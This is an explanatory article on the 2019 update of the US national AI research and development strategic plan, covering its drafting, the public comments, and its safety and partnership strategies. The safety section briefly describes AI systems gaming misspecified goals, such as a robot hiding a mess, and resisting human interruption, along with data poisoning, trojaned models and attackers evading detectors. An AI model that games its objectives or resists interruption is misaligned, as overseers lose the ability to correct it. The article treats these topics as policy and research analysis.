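# The 2019 Update of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan

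## How the update was drafted

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) sets priorities for the artificial intelligence (AI) research that the US government pays for, whether federal scientists do the work or outside researchers such as academics. The White House released it on 21 June 2019, under President Trump, as a revision of the council's first plan of the same title (2016), which dates from the last months of the Obama administration. The 2019 update has eight numbered strategies, and the numbers do not rank them:

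1. Long-term investment in AI research
2. Methods for people and AI systems to work together
3. The ethical, legal and societal implications of AI
4. The safety and security of AI systems
5. Shared public datasets and environments for training and testing
6. Standards and benchmarks for measuring AI
7. The needs of the AI research workforce
8. Public-private partnerships

Only the strategy on partnerships is new. The rest come from the 2016 plan.

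The 2019 update sets out "an expectation for the overall portfolio" of federal AI research and leaves each agency to decide what it will fund. It does not recommend policy or regulation on the governance or deployment of AI, set a research agenda for any agency, or assign money. The 2016 plan had the same limits, stated in much the same words.

### The 2016 plan and its recommendations

The council wrote the 2016 plan to steer federal money towards research that industry was unlikely to fund. Companies were already investing heavily in AI, but firms spend less than would be best for society on research whose benefits no single firm can keep for itself (economists call this the public goods problem). The council therefore favoured long-term, high-risk work and fields without a large consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and national security. Federal agencies had spent about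 $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and nobody had the specific job of coordinating it. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), through which agencies coordinate their computing research, had several working groups that touched on AI but none devoted to it.

The 2016 plan ended by recommending that agencies develop an implementation framework through NITRD, perhaps with new funding programs and an AI working group. It also recommended that NITRD study the AI research workforce, on which no official data existed.

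The working group was formed. The 2019 update also presents a "new framework" of three committees as fulfilling the recommendation on implementation. This is a generous reading, since one of the three, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, dates from May 2016 and had commissioned the 2016 plan. The 2016 plan also called for a framework for making progress on particular research problems, and a set of committees is at most a means of writing one. The introduction to the 2019 update does not mention the workforce study, and the update omits the chapter of recommendations.

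### Three committees and ten months

All three committees belong to the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science and technology policy across the executive branch. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science, manages the council.

The Select Committee on AI, which the White House chartered on 10 May 2018, is the most senior of three groups. Its members head the departments and agencies responsible for most federal AI research. Its co-chairs during the drafting were Michael Kratsios, the President's deputy assistant for technology policy; France Córdova, director of the National Science Foundation (NSF); and Steven Walker, director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military. The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI, made up of agency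 administrators, carries out the committee's instructions and has the standing task of maintaining the plan. The AI working group under NITRD is below the subcommittee and includes technical experts and the program managers who run research funding from day to day.

The working group was responsible for drafting the update, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In a statement in AIwire's *NSF, Federal Partners Update National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), NSF credits the Select Committee with leading the work. Both accounts can be right, since the committee had the authority and staff two levels down did most of the writing. This arrangement may help explain the plan's modesty, because program managers who write a strategy for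 their own agencies have little reason to restrict those agencies.

The Select Committee first met in June 2018, and in August the administration told it to update the 2016 plan. On 26 September NITRD's coordination office invited public comment through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2018), published at 83 Fed. Reg. 48655. The notice allowed thirty days for responses and limited them to ten pages. It invited suggestions for the "addition, removal, or modification" of strategic aims, as well as comments on how the government had carried out the existing ones. Agencies that perform or fund AI research made separate assessments.

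The comment period closed on 26 October. At its second meeting, on 30 November, the Select Committee discussed a summary of the comments and how to track the plan's implementation across government, and gave the two lower bodies their instructions. The update was released almost seven months later, after the President had signed Executive Order 13859 on American leadership in AI, and it presents itself as support for that order.

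*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) gives another account of how the public came to be consulted. According to EPIC, a Washington privacy group, the White House held a closed meeting on AI policy in May 2018. EPIC, several scientific societies and nearly 100 experts then petitioned OSTP to let the public comment. The request for information came after the petition, but EPIC does not show that the petition prompted it.

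### Testing the account of the comments

In the 2019 update, the Select Committee reports "nearly 50" responses. It says that multiple respondents from the public and government reaffirmed each of the seven strategies and that nobody called for removing any of them.

The number is correct. NITRD lists 46 responses, but they came from slightly fewer separate respondents, because IBM sent two and three scientific societies that wrote on their own behalf also signed a joint letter. A group centred on Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory, published a response to the same request that NITRD does not list (Amundson, Annis and colleagues, 2019). That text is dated 15 November 2019, nearly five months after the update came out, so it is weak evidence that NITRD left anybody off.

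The committee's sidebar on the responses mentions researchers, research organisations, professional societies, civil society groups and individuals, but omits companies. Ten companies, including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA and General Electric, sent eleven of the 46 responses, and general business or technology associations sent at least three more.

Four responses that proposed substantial changes contain no request to remove a strategy. MITRE (2018), a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, said all seven still needed attention. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI*, a summary in the files of the National Security Commission on AI, covers 42 responses and records no call for removal either. It merges IBM's two responses and leaves out three other entries on NITRD's list. Its notes on each response are only a few lines long and may miss things, and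 the agencies' own assessments are not on NITRD's list, but the committee's claim about removals is probably true.

A respondent could also want a strategy kept and still think its contents wrong, which was roughly the view two respondents took of Strategy 3, on ethics. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, doubted that researchers could design justice and fairness into AI systems without settling very old philosophical disputes. He wanted the strategy widened to cover ways of correcting identifiable harms after they occur (Hagemann, 2018, *Request for Information Response*).

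The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank on data and technology policy, objected to the goal of fairness, transparency and accountability "by design". It argued that developers are responsible for design, but the organisation that deploys a system makes the decisions that matter most to the public. It added that publishing the code would often reveal little, since even the developers of some systems cannot explain how those systems reach their results. The center instead proposed research on "algorithmic accountability", meaning controls that let an operator check that a system works as intended and correct the harm when it does not. These controls would include explainability, measures of confidence and analysis of errors. Neither respondent called for removal, so both responses are consistent with the committee's claim.

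### Requests that the drafters met

The call for more partnership with industry got the largest response, a separate strategy in the plan. The NSCAI summary lists public-private collaboration first among its themes. MITRE estimated that federal investment in AI research had grown to just over $1.5 billion, compared with about $6 billion of American venture capital in 2017, not counting what large companies spent internally. A plan that covered only federal spending would therefore have left out most of the country's investment. MITRE wanted the government to track private investment, join partnerships and spend its own money on the gaps. Companies stood to benefit from closer partnership, and Anduril, a defence technology firm, wanted large contracts for talented businesses. Support also came from outside industry, though MITRE warned that the usual federal incentives might not attract partners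 in a field where the government was neither the main sponsor nor the intellectual leader.

Respondents also pressed for trustworthy AI. The NSCAI summary lists nine of them under eliminating algorithmic bias and five under explainability, a system's ability to give reasons for its output that a person can follow. The 2019 update acknowledges this demand in its executive summary and includes "robust and trustworthy" in the heading of the new text for Strategy 4.

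The drafters could meet both requests by adding text, without changing what kind of document the plan was. The Center for Data Innovation asked for slightly more and had less success. It reported that in 2017 NSF had received $174 million worth of competitive or highly competitive AI proposals that it could not afford to fund, compared with $122 million a year for core AI research. The center accepted that the plan was not a budget proposal, but wanted it to stress that Congress should close the gap. The new text for Strategy 1 calls for sustained investment but does not name a sum or appeal to Congress.

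### Requests that they did not meet

MITRE's main complaint concerned the plan's limits themselves. By declining to define agendas for agencies, it argued, the 2016 drafters had reduced the NSTC to following and reporting on research when it could have been driving it. MITRE asked for:

- specific outcomes in place of general aims
- a lead agency for each outcome
- regular tracking by the Select Committee
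- an instruction to agencies to support the plan in their research budgets
- close review of those budgets by OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the President's budget

It pointed out that the executive order on the NSTC's functions already lets the council advise on agencies' research budgets, and that earlier NSTC plans were most effective when budget staff enforced them.

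Justifying the refusal by the plan's limits is circular, because those limits were what MITRE wanted lifted. There is a real argument for keeping them, since agencies have different missions and a central plan could push them into work that suits none of them. The Software & Information Industry Association asked for the opposite of what MITRE wanted, that the plan should not dictate research plans to agencies, so the drafters could not satisfy both.

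The 2019 update has no chapter on tracking, an omission that is harder to explain because a committee can track what agencies do without telling them what to do. The American Medical Informatics Association had proposed annual reports from departments for this purpose, and the Select Committee itself had assigned the working group to draft an approach to tracking. The update also calls for "detailed roadmaps" to implement the plan but doesn't say who should write them. The working group does report federal AI spending each year, and NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* describes what agencies achieved. These reports are at best a partial answer, because without stated outcomes a progress report can list activity but can't show where agencies fell short.

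The Niskanen Center also wanted an eighth strategy, but a very different one. Hagemann proposed that the government identify rules and policies that might hinder the research, deployment and adoption of AI, in federal agencies and in the private sector. He pointed out that OSTP's founding statute charges it with reviewing regulations that may interfere with desirable innovation and recommending changes. He also cited self-driving cars, which DARPA's competitions had helped to create. Because nobody had dealt with the motor vehicle rules in time, he argued, regulators were now writing new ones in a hurry.

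Most of this proposal falls outside a plan that recommends no regulatory action on deployment. OSTP could still carry out its statutory duty in another document, so the refusal does not show whether the proposal had merit. But the limit may not cover the whole proposal, because a review of rules that obstruct *research* is close to the plan's subject. The University of Texas at Austin made a similar request in its response, asking for the removal of obstacles to studying the fairness, security and social effects of AI. The drafters could have adopted this part and left out the rest.

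EPIC asked NSF to adopt the Universal Guidelines for AI and enforce them across funding, research and deployment. The guidelines list twelve rights and obligations, and more than 250 organisations and experts had endorsed them that October. The last guideline obliges an institution to terminate an AI system once human control of it "is no longer possible". EPIC applied this to autonomous vehicles and weapons, and also to hiring software that turns out to be discriminatory.

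In this case, the plan's limits do explain the refusal. A duty to shut a system down is a rule for its operator, and a list of research priorities cannot impose one. But EPIC paired the duty with a request for research on tools for detecting a loss of control, and on how much autonomy is appropriate in a given application. The plan's limits did not rule out that request. The duty also depends on the research, because an operator who cannot tell when control has been lost cannot comply with it.

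### The update boxes

The drafters kept the 2016 wording of the seven original strategies and made minor edits to the general section that introduces them. They put new material in a shaded update box at the head of each strategy, above the 2016 text. The box for Strategy 1, for example, describes what had changed in machine learning since 2016, restates the case for fundamental research, and has a sidebar of programs that NSF, DARPA and the National Institutes of Health had started or continued since then. The drafters warn in the introduction that some details in the 2016 text "may have become out of date".

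This approach makes it easy to see what the Trump administration added to an Obama administration document, which is rare in a revised government plan. It also meant that agencies that had organised their work around the seven strategies did not have to start again. It was presumably quicker as well, and it was consistent with the comments, in which hardly anybody had attacked the overall structure.

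The drawback is that the drafters could add to the 2016 text but not correct it. Their warning about old details does not identify which ones are old, so readers have to work that out. For example, according to the 2016 text of Strategy 7, no official data on the AI workforce "currently exist" and "recent reports" point to a shortage of experts. This text appears under a box from 2019, but "currently" refers to 2016 and the reports date from 2015 and early 2016.

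The format also disadvantaged respondents who had objected to a particular passage. The 2019 update kept the heading on fairness, transparency and accountability by design, which the Center for Data Innovation had criticised at length, and the 2016 text beneath it. A box above such a passage can add to it or even conflict with it, but the drafters did not say which text an agency should follow where the two differ.

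## The seven strategies kept from 2016, and the one on safety

The table covers each strategy kept from 2016 except the one on safety. It gives the main emphasis that the National Science and Technology Council added in the strategy's update box, with an example from the same box.

| Strategy | Emphasis added in 2019 | Example from the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Sustained funding for fundamental work, including fields beyond machine learning such as commonsense reasoning and planning | DARPA's AI Next campaign, a multiyear investment |
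| 2. People and AI working together | The future of work, with AI that complements human abilities | Weather forecasters who oversee AI predictions of severe storms |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | Trustworthy AI, and joint work with specialists in law, ethics and social science | DARPA's Explainable AI program |
| 5. Shared data and environments | Access to federal data, models and computing; bias and privacy in datasets | A Department of Veterans Affairs project linking medical and genomic data |
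| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Technical standards for reliable and trustworthy systems | Federal experts' work on an international AI standards committee |
| 7. Research workforce | Industry's pull on university researchers; training for users of AI as well as its developers | A new track in an Energy Department graduate fellowship |

Two of these boxes are relevant to safety. In the box for Strategy 6, the 2019 update acknowledges that work on AI standards had grown faster than new benchmarks, particularly benchmarks for trustworthiness. Tests of error rates and computing speed were much more common, so an agency in 2019 could measure how often a system was wrong more easily than whether anyone should rely on it. The Explainable AI program, described in the box for Strategy 3, aimed to build systems that explain themselves without losing accuracy. The 2016 text of Strategy 4 also describes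 this difficulty, noting that decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests, have built-in explanations but are generally less accurate.

### The 2016 text on safety

Strategy 4 has an older layer, mostly about systems that go wrong by themselves, and a newer one, mostly about people who attack them. In the older layer, the 2016 plan lists four sources of difficulty:

- Complex environments: a system may face more possible situations than anyone can test, including some that its designers never considered.
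- Emergent behaviour: a system that keeps learning after its release may come to behave in ways that are hard to predict, because much of that learning happens without supervision.
- Goal misspecification: human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goal in the program may differ from the one the programmer had in mind.
- Human-machine interaction: a system's performance depends on how people respond to it, and people respond differently.

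Goal misspecification is probably the least familiar of these. For example, a cleaning robot might cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. The example comes from X, Google's experimental laboratory, and appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a collection by MIRI, a non-profit that studies the long-term safety of AI.

The 2016 plan calls for research on explanations, users' trust, verification and validation, and defence against attacks. Verification establishes that a system meets its formal specification, while validation establishes that it meets its user's needs. If the specification required only a room with no visible mess, the cleaning robot could pass verification but would still fail validation.

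The 2016 text ends with a paragraph on long-term safety. It foresees that AI systems "may eventually become capable of 'recursive self-improvement'", in which software makes substantial changes to itself and human programmers no longer do so. The paragraph has four research aims:

- self-monitoring, in which the system's architecture includes a check that its behaviour still fits its designers' original goals
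- confinement, which keeps a system from getting out while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users value or intend
- values that provably resist self-modification, so that a system can rewrite its own code and still keep them

Monitoring a system's behaviour against its original goals, or proving that those goals can't change, protects a badly specified goal as well as a good one, so much depends on value learning. But the paragraph leaves a gap here by referring only to the values of "users". In comments on a later revision of the plan, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *RFI Response* (2022) raises the question of whom AI systems are aligned to. A system that serves one person needs a fundamentally different design from one that serves society as a whole, and that person and society may want different things.

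The paragraph also omits any aim of keeping people able to stop a system. Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on long-term risks, had suggested this aim to the White House in 2016, in a response that MIRI excerpts. He proposed research on "interruptibility", meaning ways to remove an algorithm's incentive to resist human interference. The 2016 plan comes closest when it remarks that people tend to trust systems from which they can recover control. But that remark describes trusted systems, such as a car's manual controls, and the plan does not turn it into a research aim for self-modifying systems.

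In 2016 the word "eventually" fitted the usual view, since most AI researchers, according to the plan, thought general AI was still decades away.

### The 2019 box

The 2019 drafters report rapid growth in the understanding of AI safety and security since 2016, but much of the new knowledge was about new problems. It had become clearer how an attacker could make a system do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. The box has an example of each:

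- An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, so that the system misjudges it.
- Data poisoning is the corruption of training data, so that the system learns something false or harmful.
- Model inversion is the use of a model's responses to reconstruct information about its training data.

Technical solutions to these problems, the drafters concede, "remain elusive".

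They add that a larger system inherits the weaknesses of any AI component inside it, along with demanding requirements such as very low error rates when the volume of data is high. Suppose, for example, that a detector screens a million events a day on a computer network, ten of which are real attacks. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless events. Even if it also catches all ten attacks, only about 1% of its alarms are genuine. An analyst who spends five minutes on each alarm would need more than 80 hours to get through one day's alarms. If the network automatically blocks whatever the detector flags, it also blocks the 1,000 harmless events. To bring the false alarms down to ten a day, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.001%.

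Missed attacks are harder to quantify because attackers adapt. The box describes evasion, in which an attacker changes behaviour to escape detection. A low miss rate in testing is a poor guide to performance against such an attacker. The 2019 Update therefore calls for algorithms with provable guarantees against classes of adversaries, which would hold however an attacker in the class behaves.

The 2019 update also says researchers should consider safety and security throughout a system's life, from the first design and the choice of data to operation and monitoring. It warns that the phrase "safety (or security) by design" might suggest that only designers need to worry. The Center for Data Innovation had objected to fairness "by design" in Strategy 3 for much the same reason, but the update kept that phrase.

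Some of the box seems to come from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society with over 3,000 members. In its letter in NITRD's *AI RFI Responses* (2018), AAAI asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering, which could learn from safety engineering in other fields. It argued that losing control of an AI system is "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous or semi-autonomous system. The drafters repeat the advice about other fields in very similar words but don't accept AAAI's reason for it. They think problems specific to AI make new techniques for testing and formal verification critical.

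They define success as a system that "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more". This is a sensible standard for security, where the danger is an attacker who makes the system do something else. It is less useful against goal misspecification, because proving that a system meets its specification doesn't help when the specification is wrong. The 2016 text below the box covers that case, so the two are better read together than as an old version and its replacement.

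The box ends with a call for new metrics and benchmarks for the safety of "increasingly powerful systems". These metrics are meant to be understandable, so that policymakers, companies and the public can judge how safe AI is. The box does not propose any particular metric, and it predicts that growing complexity will make it harder to verify that systems perform correctly.

### The programs in the box

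The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the intelligence agencies, announced two programs on AI security in December 2018. Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS) addressed attacks that extract private information from a model. Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) aimed to detect hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. DARPA followed in February 2019 with Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a program on defences against deceptive inputs. Together, the programs covered the three risks described in the box, that systems may reveal, learn or do the wrong thing.

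All three programs were less than seven months old when the update came out and had had little time to produce results, so the list is evidence of what agencies had chosen to fund. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still calls for better defences against manipulated inputs, poisoned data and model inversion, and its text on safety mentions none of the three programs.

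The box also cites *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, the Transportation Department's October 2018 guidance, which sets out principles for bringing automated vehicles safely into the transport system. By May 2019, fourteen companies had published voluntary assessments of how they would build safety into the design and testing of automated driving. This is an odd entry in a list of research programs, since the companies were describing their own practices and the department was not funding research into new ones. The remaining entry is a Defense Department commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety".

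None of these entries is a program on self-monitoring, confinement, value learning or values that survive self-modification. Agencies may have funded such work under other headings, but the 2019 Update does not mention it in this list, where it would have fit.

### Why the long-term paragraph survived

The 2019 update keeps the long-term paragraph word for word, but it also keeps the rest of the 2016 text of the strategies, so this alone is weak evidence that the drafters agreed with the paragraph. They did go back over the old text. They added a footnote in Strategy 6 saying that an engineering society was no longer a partner in a robotics competition, and another, just above the long-term paragraph, saying that the federal cybersecurity research plan was due for an update in 2019. They added no note to the paragraph itself.

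The new text is better evidence that the 2019 update endorses the long-term paragraph. The Strategy 4 box calls for methods for the "containment" of AI that keep pace with its capability, which is close to the 2016 aim of confinement. The Strategy 2 box describes value alignment, the design of systems whose aims match human values, as an open area of research. The drafters would have had little reason to write either sentence if they thought the long-term paragraph was outdated.

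The public comments gave the drafters no reason to remove the safety strategy and only limited support for keeping it. NITRD lists Jack Clark as the respondent for OpenAI, then a non-profit research company. According to NSCAI's summary, OpenAI asked the government to prioritise investment in AI safety research, invest in talent and measure AI with attention to "dual use", meaning technology with both civilian and military or harmful applications. These requests overlap with the themes of *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), presented to a House subcommittee that April, which covered ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI. The drafters responded with more text on safety, but they could not give it priority because the plan neither ranks its strategies nor assigns money.

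AAAI wanted safety research for more immediate reasons. It noted that AI systems continue learning after release and asked for methods, including self-monitoring, to keep this learning within safety limits. It also suggested using AI to watch other AI systems for dangerous behaviour and shut them down safely. But its letter added that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI" and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research, which a drafter could have cited as a reason to cut the long-term paragraph.

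The sceptical passage in AAAI's October 2018 letter also appears in its 2016 response, which MIRI excerpts. Both versions refer to Bostrom's "recent book", which was four years old by the time of the letter, and to commentary in the popular media "over the past year". The letter is therefore good evidence that AAAI hadn't changed its position, but weaker evidence that it had reconsidered the question.

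The Obama administration had not treated the paragraph as a warning either. In a companion report to the 2016 plan, which MIRI quotes at length, officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". They argued that near- to medium-term policy should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. They wanted the government to address existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

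This argument is convincing for explainability and defence against attacks, which are useful in any case. It is weaker for research on values that resist self-modification, which has little use unless systems begin to rewrite themselves. The companion report covers such work only through its general support for longer-term research. On this view, an administration could fund the research without sharing the fear behind it, and the 2019 drafters could keep the paragraph for the same reason. Most likely, they had no objection to long-term safety research but gave it no priority, so keeping the paragraph was only slightly more deliberate than inertia.

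### The 2023 rewrite

When the government invited comments on a further revision in 2022, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, supported all eight strategies but proposed changes to seven. For Strategy 4, it wanted a research program that changes as AI does. It reasoned that harm from AI becomes more frequent as its use spreads and more severe when it is used in high-stakes settings. It also said that general-purpose systems, which many sectors share, may add to the risk of catastrophe. It expected some safety methods to keep working on more advanced systems and others to need adapting, so researchers would have to anticipate those systems. It also argued on economic grounds that safer systems could be used in more sensitive settings.

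The institute's case for long-term research is broader than the one in the 2016 paragraph, where the danger depends on a single capability, self-modification. An agency could read "may eventually" there as permission to wait until that capability appears. The institute argues that the risk grows with each increase in capability or use, so agencies have no threshold to wait for.

The White House rewrote Strategy 4 in 2023 and replaced the long-term paragraph. The new version names an "existential risk", a threat to humanity's survival or future, from artificial general intelligence developed "through self-modifying AI or other means". With "or other means", the risk no longer depends on self-modification. That fits the institute's argument, although nothing in the plan shows that its comments led to the change. The 2023 version also warns of large and unpredictable harms once AI is part of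 every area of daily life, and it adds "specification gaming", in which a system learns to meet its numerical targets without doing the task.

The new paragraph is much more explicit about the danger than the 2016 version, which describes self-improving software without mentioning the harm it might do. But it is less useful as a guide to research, because it replaces the four aims with a statement that the risks are hard to quantify and need more study. An official who wanted to fund work on confinement or value learning could cite the 2019 update for support, but the 2023 safety strategy names neither.

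Specification gaming is also strangely placed among the long-term risks. It is a form of goal misspecification, which the 2016 plan had listed as a difficulty with AI systems in general, and the cleaning robot could hide a mess without advanced intelligence.

Elsewhere in the strategy, the 2023 Update is more concrete. It calls for ways to test systems made up of many AI and conventional parts, and for wider access to large models so that researchers outside the richest organisations can study their safety. It also raises the question, not put directly in the earlier texts, of how much testing is enough before the release of a system whose behaviour varies from one run to the next, or which nobody can fully explain. It calls this question fundamental and leaves it to researchers to answer.

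## The new strategy on public-private partnerships

Strategy 8 is the only new strategy in the 2019 update. It calls for federal agencies to form more public-private partnerships, in which they share money, data, facilities or staff with companies, universities or other outside bodies for research. The National Science and Technology Council added it because privately funded AI research had grown fast, industry was adopting AI quickly, and many of the 2018 respondents wanted the federal government to work more closely with companies.

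The growth of private research could also be a reason for the government to reduce its role. The 2016 plan justified federal spending as a way to support research that industry was unlikely to fund. In the letter that opens the 2019 update, Michael Kratsios warns against needlessly duplicating industry's investments. So a partnership is easiest to justify when a company and the public both want the research and neither would pay for all of it alone.

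### Two examples from the history of AI

The 2019 Update argues that federal, university and company research benefit one another. Universities do fundamental research with federal money, and companies turn the published results into products. Companies also bring universities practical problems to work on, along with data, equipment and jobs for students.

One of the plan's two examples is the convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns from large amounts of data. According to the plan, it came out of federal investments in the late 1980s, when researchers had too little data and computing power to make it accurate. It came back into use once they had more of both and better ways to structure the networks. Universities and companies, partly with government money, then cut the error rate of speech recognition enough to make real-time translation possible.

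The other example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to a desired outcome. Federal agencies invested in it in the 1980s and 1990s. It later contributed to self-driving cars and to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go.

Both examples are good evidence for patient funding, but they support Strategy 1, on long-term research, better than Strategy 8. The federal money came decades before the commercial payoff, and the 2019 Update does not describe a formal partnership in either case. Agencies might have got much the same result by funding universities and letting companies use the published research. The neural network example does lend some support to sharing data and computing, since a shortage of both had held the field back.

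The 2019 Update also uses two successes chosen in hindsight, which are little evidence of how often such investments pay off. AlphaGo is an awkward example for a strategy that praises a "uniquely American innovation ecosystem", because DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, built it. For AlphaGo's victories since 2016, the Update cites a 2014 report, which predates them.

### Four kinds of partnership

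The strategy has four categories:

- Individual projects: university researchers work with an agency, a company or an international organisation on a problem of common interest.
- Joint programs: an agency and an outside partner together fund open, precompetitive, fundamental research.
- Research infrastructure: partners contribute money, equipment or services to facilities that many researchers use.
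- Workforce development: partners from several sectors produce teaching materials and try to broaden participation in technical fields.

The 2019 update does not define "precompetitive". The word usually describes research early enough that rival companies can share the results and still compete on the products they build from them. It would cover a general method for measuring bias in speech recognition, but not the tuning of one company's voice assistant. The 2016 plan's public goods argument applies directly to such research, so a federal contribution is easiest to defend there.

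The 2019 Update bases its intellectual property rule for joint programs on the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980. The act lets universities, non-profits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal money, and in return the government gets a free, non-exclusive licence to use them. Under the plan, an outside partner that contributes resources generally gets the same rights as the government. If a university patents an invention from a joint program, it owns the patent, but a company that helped pay for the program can use the invention without charge.

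Such a licence is probably worth more to a company than to the government, which needs inventions mainly for its own purposes. The company can put the invention into products, while a rival may have to pay the university for permission to do the same. Research can therefore give the partner an advantage even when anyone can read it.

The 2019 Update lists several existing agency partnerships, some of which fit the four categories poorly. The Defense Innovation Unit, part of the Defense Department, looks for commercial technology that meets a military need and offers companies pilot contracts. If a pilot succeeds, any part of the department can sign a follow-on contract. This is a quick way to buy technology, but it need not produce any open research. At the Department of Homeland Security, the Silicon Valley Innovation Program takes pitches from entrepreneurs through a simplified application,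 invests alongside others and helps bring the results to market.

NSF's work with the Partnership on AI, an organisation with members from several sectors that studies AI's effects on society, is much closer to a joint program. The two support high-risk research on questions that are both social and technical. An agency buying a product mostly needs to know whether it works, but one funding open research with a company also has to protect the researchers' independence. Strategy 8 treats both as partnerships without discussing this difference.

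### The fairness program with Amazon

The clearest test of that independence is a program listed under Strategy 3, in which NSF and Amazon jointly fund research on fairness in AI. It began in March 2019, three months before the update, so the plan did not cause it. The partners committed up to $10 million each over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*. In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects, each with a budget of $750,000 to $1.25 million.

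Applicants submitted one budget, and the partners told the winners afterwards how they would divide it. NSF paid its share as a grant and Amazon paid through its own contract or gift, which makes Amazon's share hard to trace. NSF warns in its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* that its published award budgets leave out Amazon's money. The amounts that Amazon Science, the company's research website, gives for the 2022 awards probably also omit one partner's share, since several are around $393,000 and the call for that round required a total budget of at least $600,000.

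NSF alone chose the projects. Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or see the proposals, and received only summary figures such as the number of submissions. After the selection, Amazon could require calls, site visits and reports in its own format, though NSF told researchers not to give Amazon confidential information. Amazon's staff could advise a project if the researchers agreed, but could not direct it.

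Researchers had to publish all their results, data and software promptly, with a delay allowed for patent applications. They also had to release their code under a permissive open-source licence, which lets anyone build on it without publishing the result. The call ruled out licences such as the GPL, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code. NSF and Amazon received a free licence to any inventions, much as in the plan's Bayh-Dole rule, and could pass it on to others.

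The program made 34 awards in three rounds. The last round, in 2022, consisted of 13 awards worth up to $9.5 million. Some topics were close to Amazon's business, such as speech recognition that works for more kinds of speaker, and fair algorithms for auctions, pricing and marketing (NSF, 2022). Others were less related to it, such as software that makes legal documents understandable to the public (NSF, 2021).

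### The objection to company money

In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler (2019) objected to companies having the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society. He argued for public funding of such research and did not trust industry money to fill the gap "without corrupting the process". He also wanted governments to make companies share data with publicly funded researchers in protected databases.

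Amazon had a direct interest in the subject. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* recounted an MIT study that had found Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition, unreliable at identifying the sex of people with darker skin, a finding Amazon disputed. In a separate American Civil Liberties Union test, the service wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington told VentureBeat that the program let Amazon benefit from the reputation of NSF's peer review. He thought Amazon should simply give the agency the money.

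AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reports NSF's reply. The agency pointed out that Amazon had no part in selecting projects, that the results were open and that there were limits on its advisers. It also argued that partnerships give university researchers practical problems to work on, and that many other organisations would benefit from the work.

This is a good answer to the worry that Amazon would pick friendly researchers or hide bad results, but it does not address Benkler's main point, about who frames the questions. The call for proposals described the goal as AI systems that people will readily accept and deploy. A researcher who suspected that some systems should not be deployed would have had trouble fitting a proposal to that goal. The call also mentioned Amazon's separate research awards, and anyone hoping for one had a reason not to offend the company.

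It is hard to know how much of this framing came from Amazon. Federal officials had already emphasised technical approaches to fairness in the 2016 plan, before the partnership existed. The call also welcomed proofs that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, which would be inconvenient for a company that wants to advertise its product as fair.

The benefits were also modest. Amazon's $10 million over three years was about $3.3 million a year, or roughly 2% of the $174 million in competitive AI proposals that NSF reportedly could not fund in 2017. A company's data and its knowledge of how people use AI are better reasons to involve it than its money, and NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* gives both. But the 2019 call did not require Amazon to provide any data. Weber's alternative would have brought in the same money with fewer ties, and Benkler's would have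 secured the data.

### The National AI Research Institutes

NSF's next large program, the National AI Research Institutes, is more firmly connected to the plan. The institutes bring together researchers from several fields to work on problems too large or slow for an ordinary grant. In October 2019, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019) invited proposals and offered between $24 million and $124 million for up to six institutes and about eight planning grants. It cites the 2019 update's call for long-term investment and presents the institutes as a way to carry it out.

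However, that call comes from Strategy 1, and NSF's partners in the first round were four federal departments. NSF's letter in UCD4IDS's *Call for Proposals on the National AI Research Institutes* also mentions Executive Order 13859 and a planning exercise by AI researchers, so the plan was not the only influence.

According to HPCwire's *NSF Partners with Amazon, Google, Intel, Accenture on Next Round* (2020), those four companies became the first to fund the institutes directly in the second round, whereas earlier company help had taken forms such as researchers and materials. The partners planned eight institutes for $160 million and ended up with eleven for as much as $220 million. Amazon and Google helped fund one at the Georgia Institute of Technology on AI for teams of caregivers, and Intel backed two others, as ExecutiveBiz's *NSF to Establish 11 More AI Research Institutes With Industry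 Support* (2021) reported. Strategy 8 recommends this kind of joint funding, but NSF already had the Amazon program as a model and might have sought company money even without the strategy.

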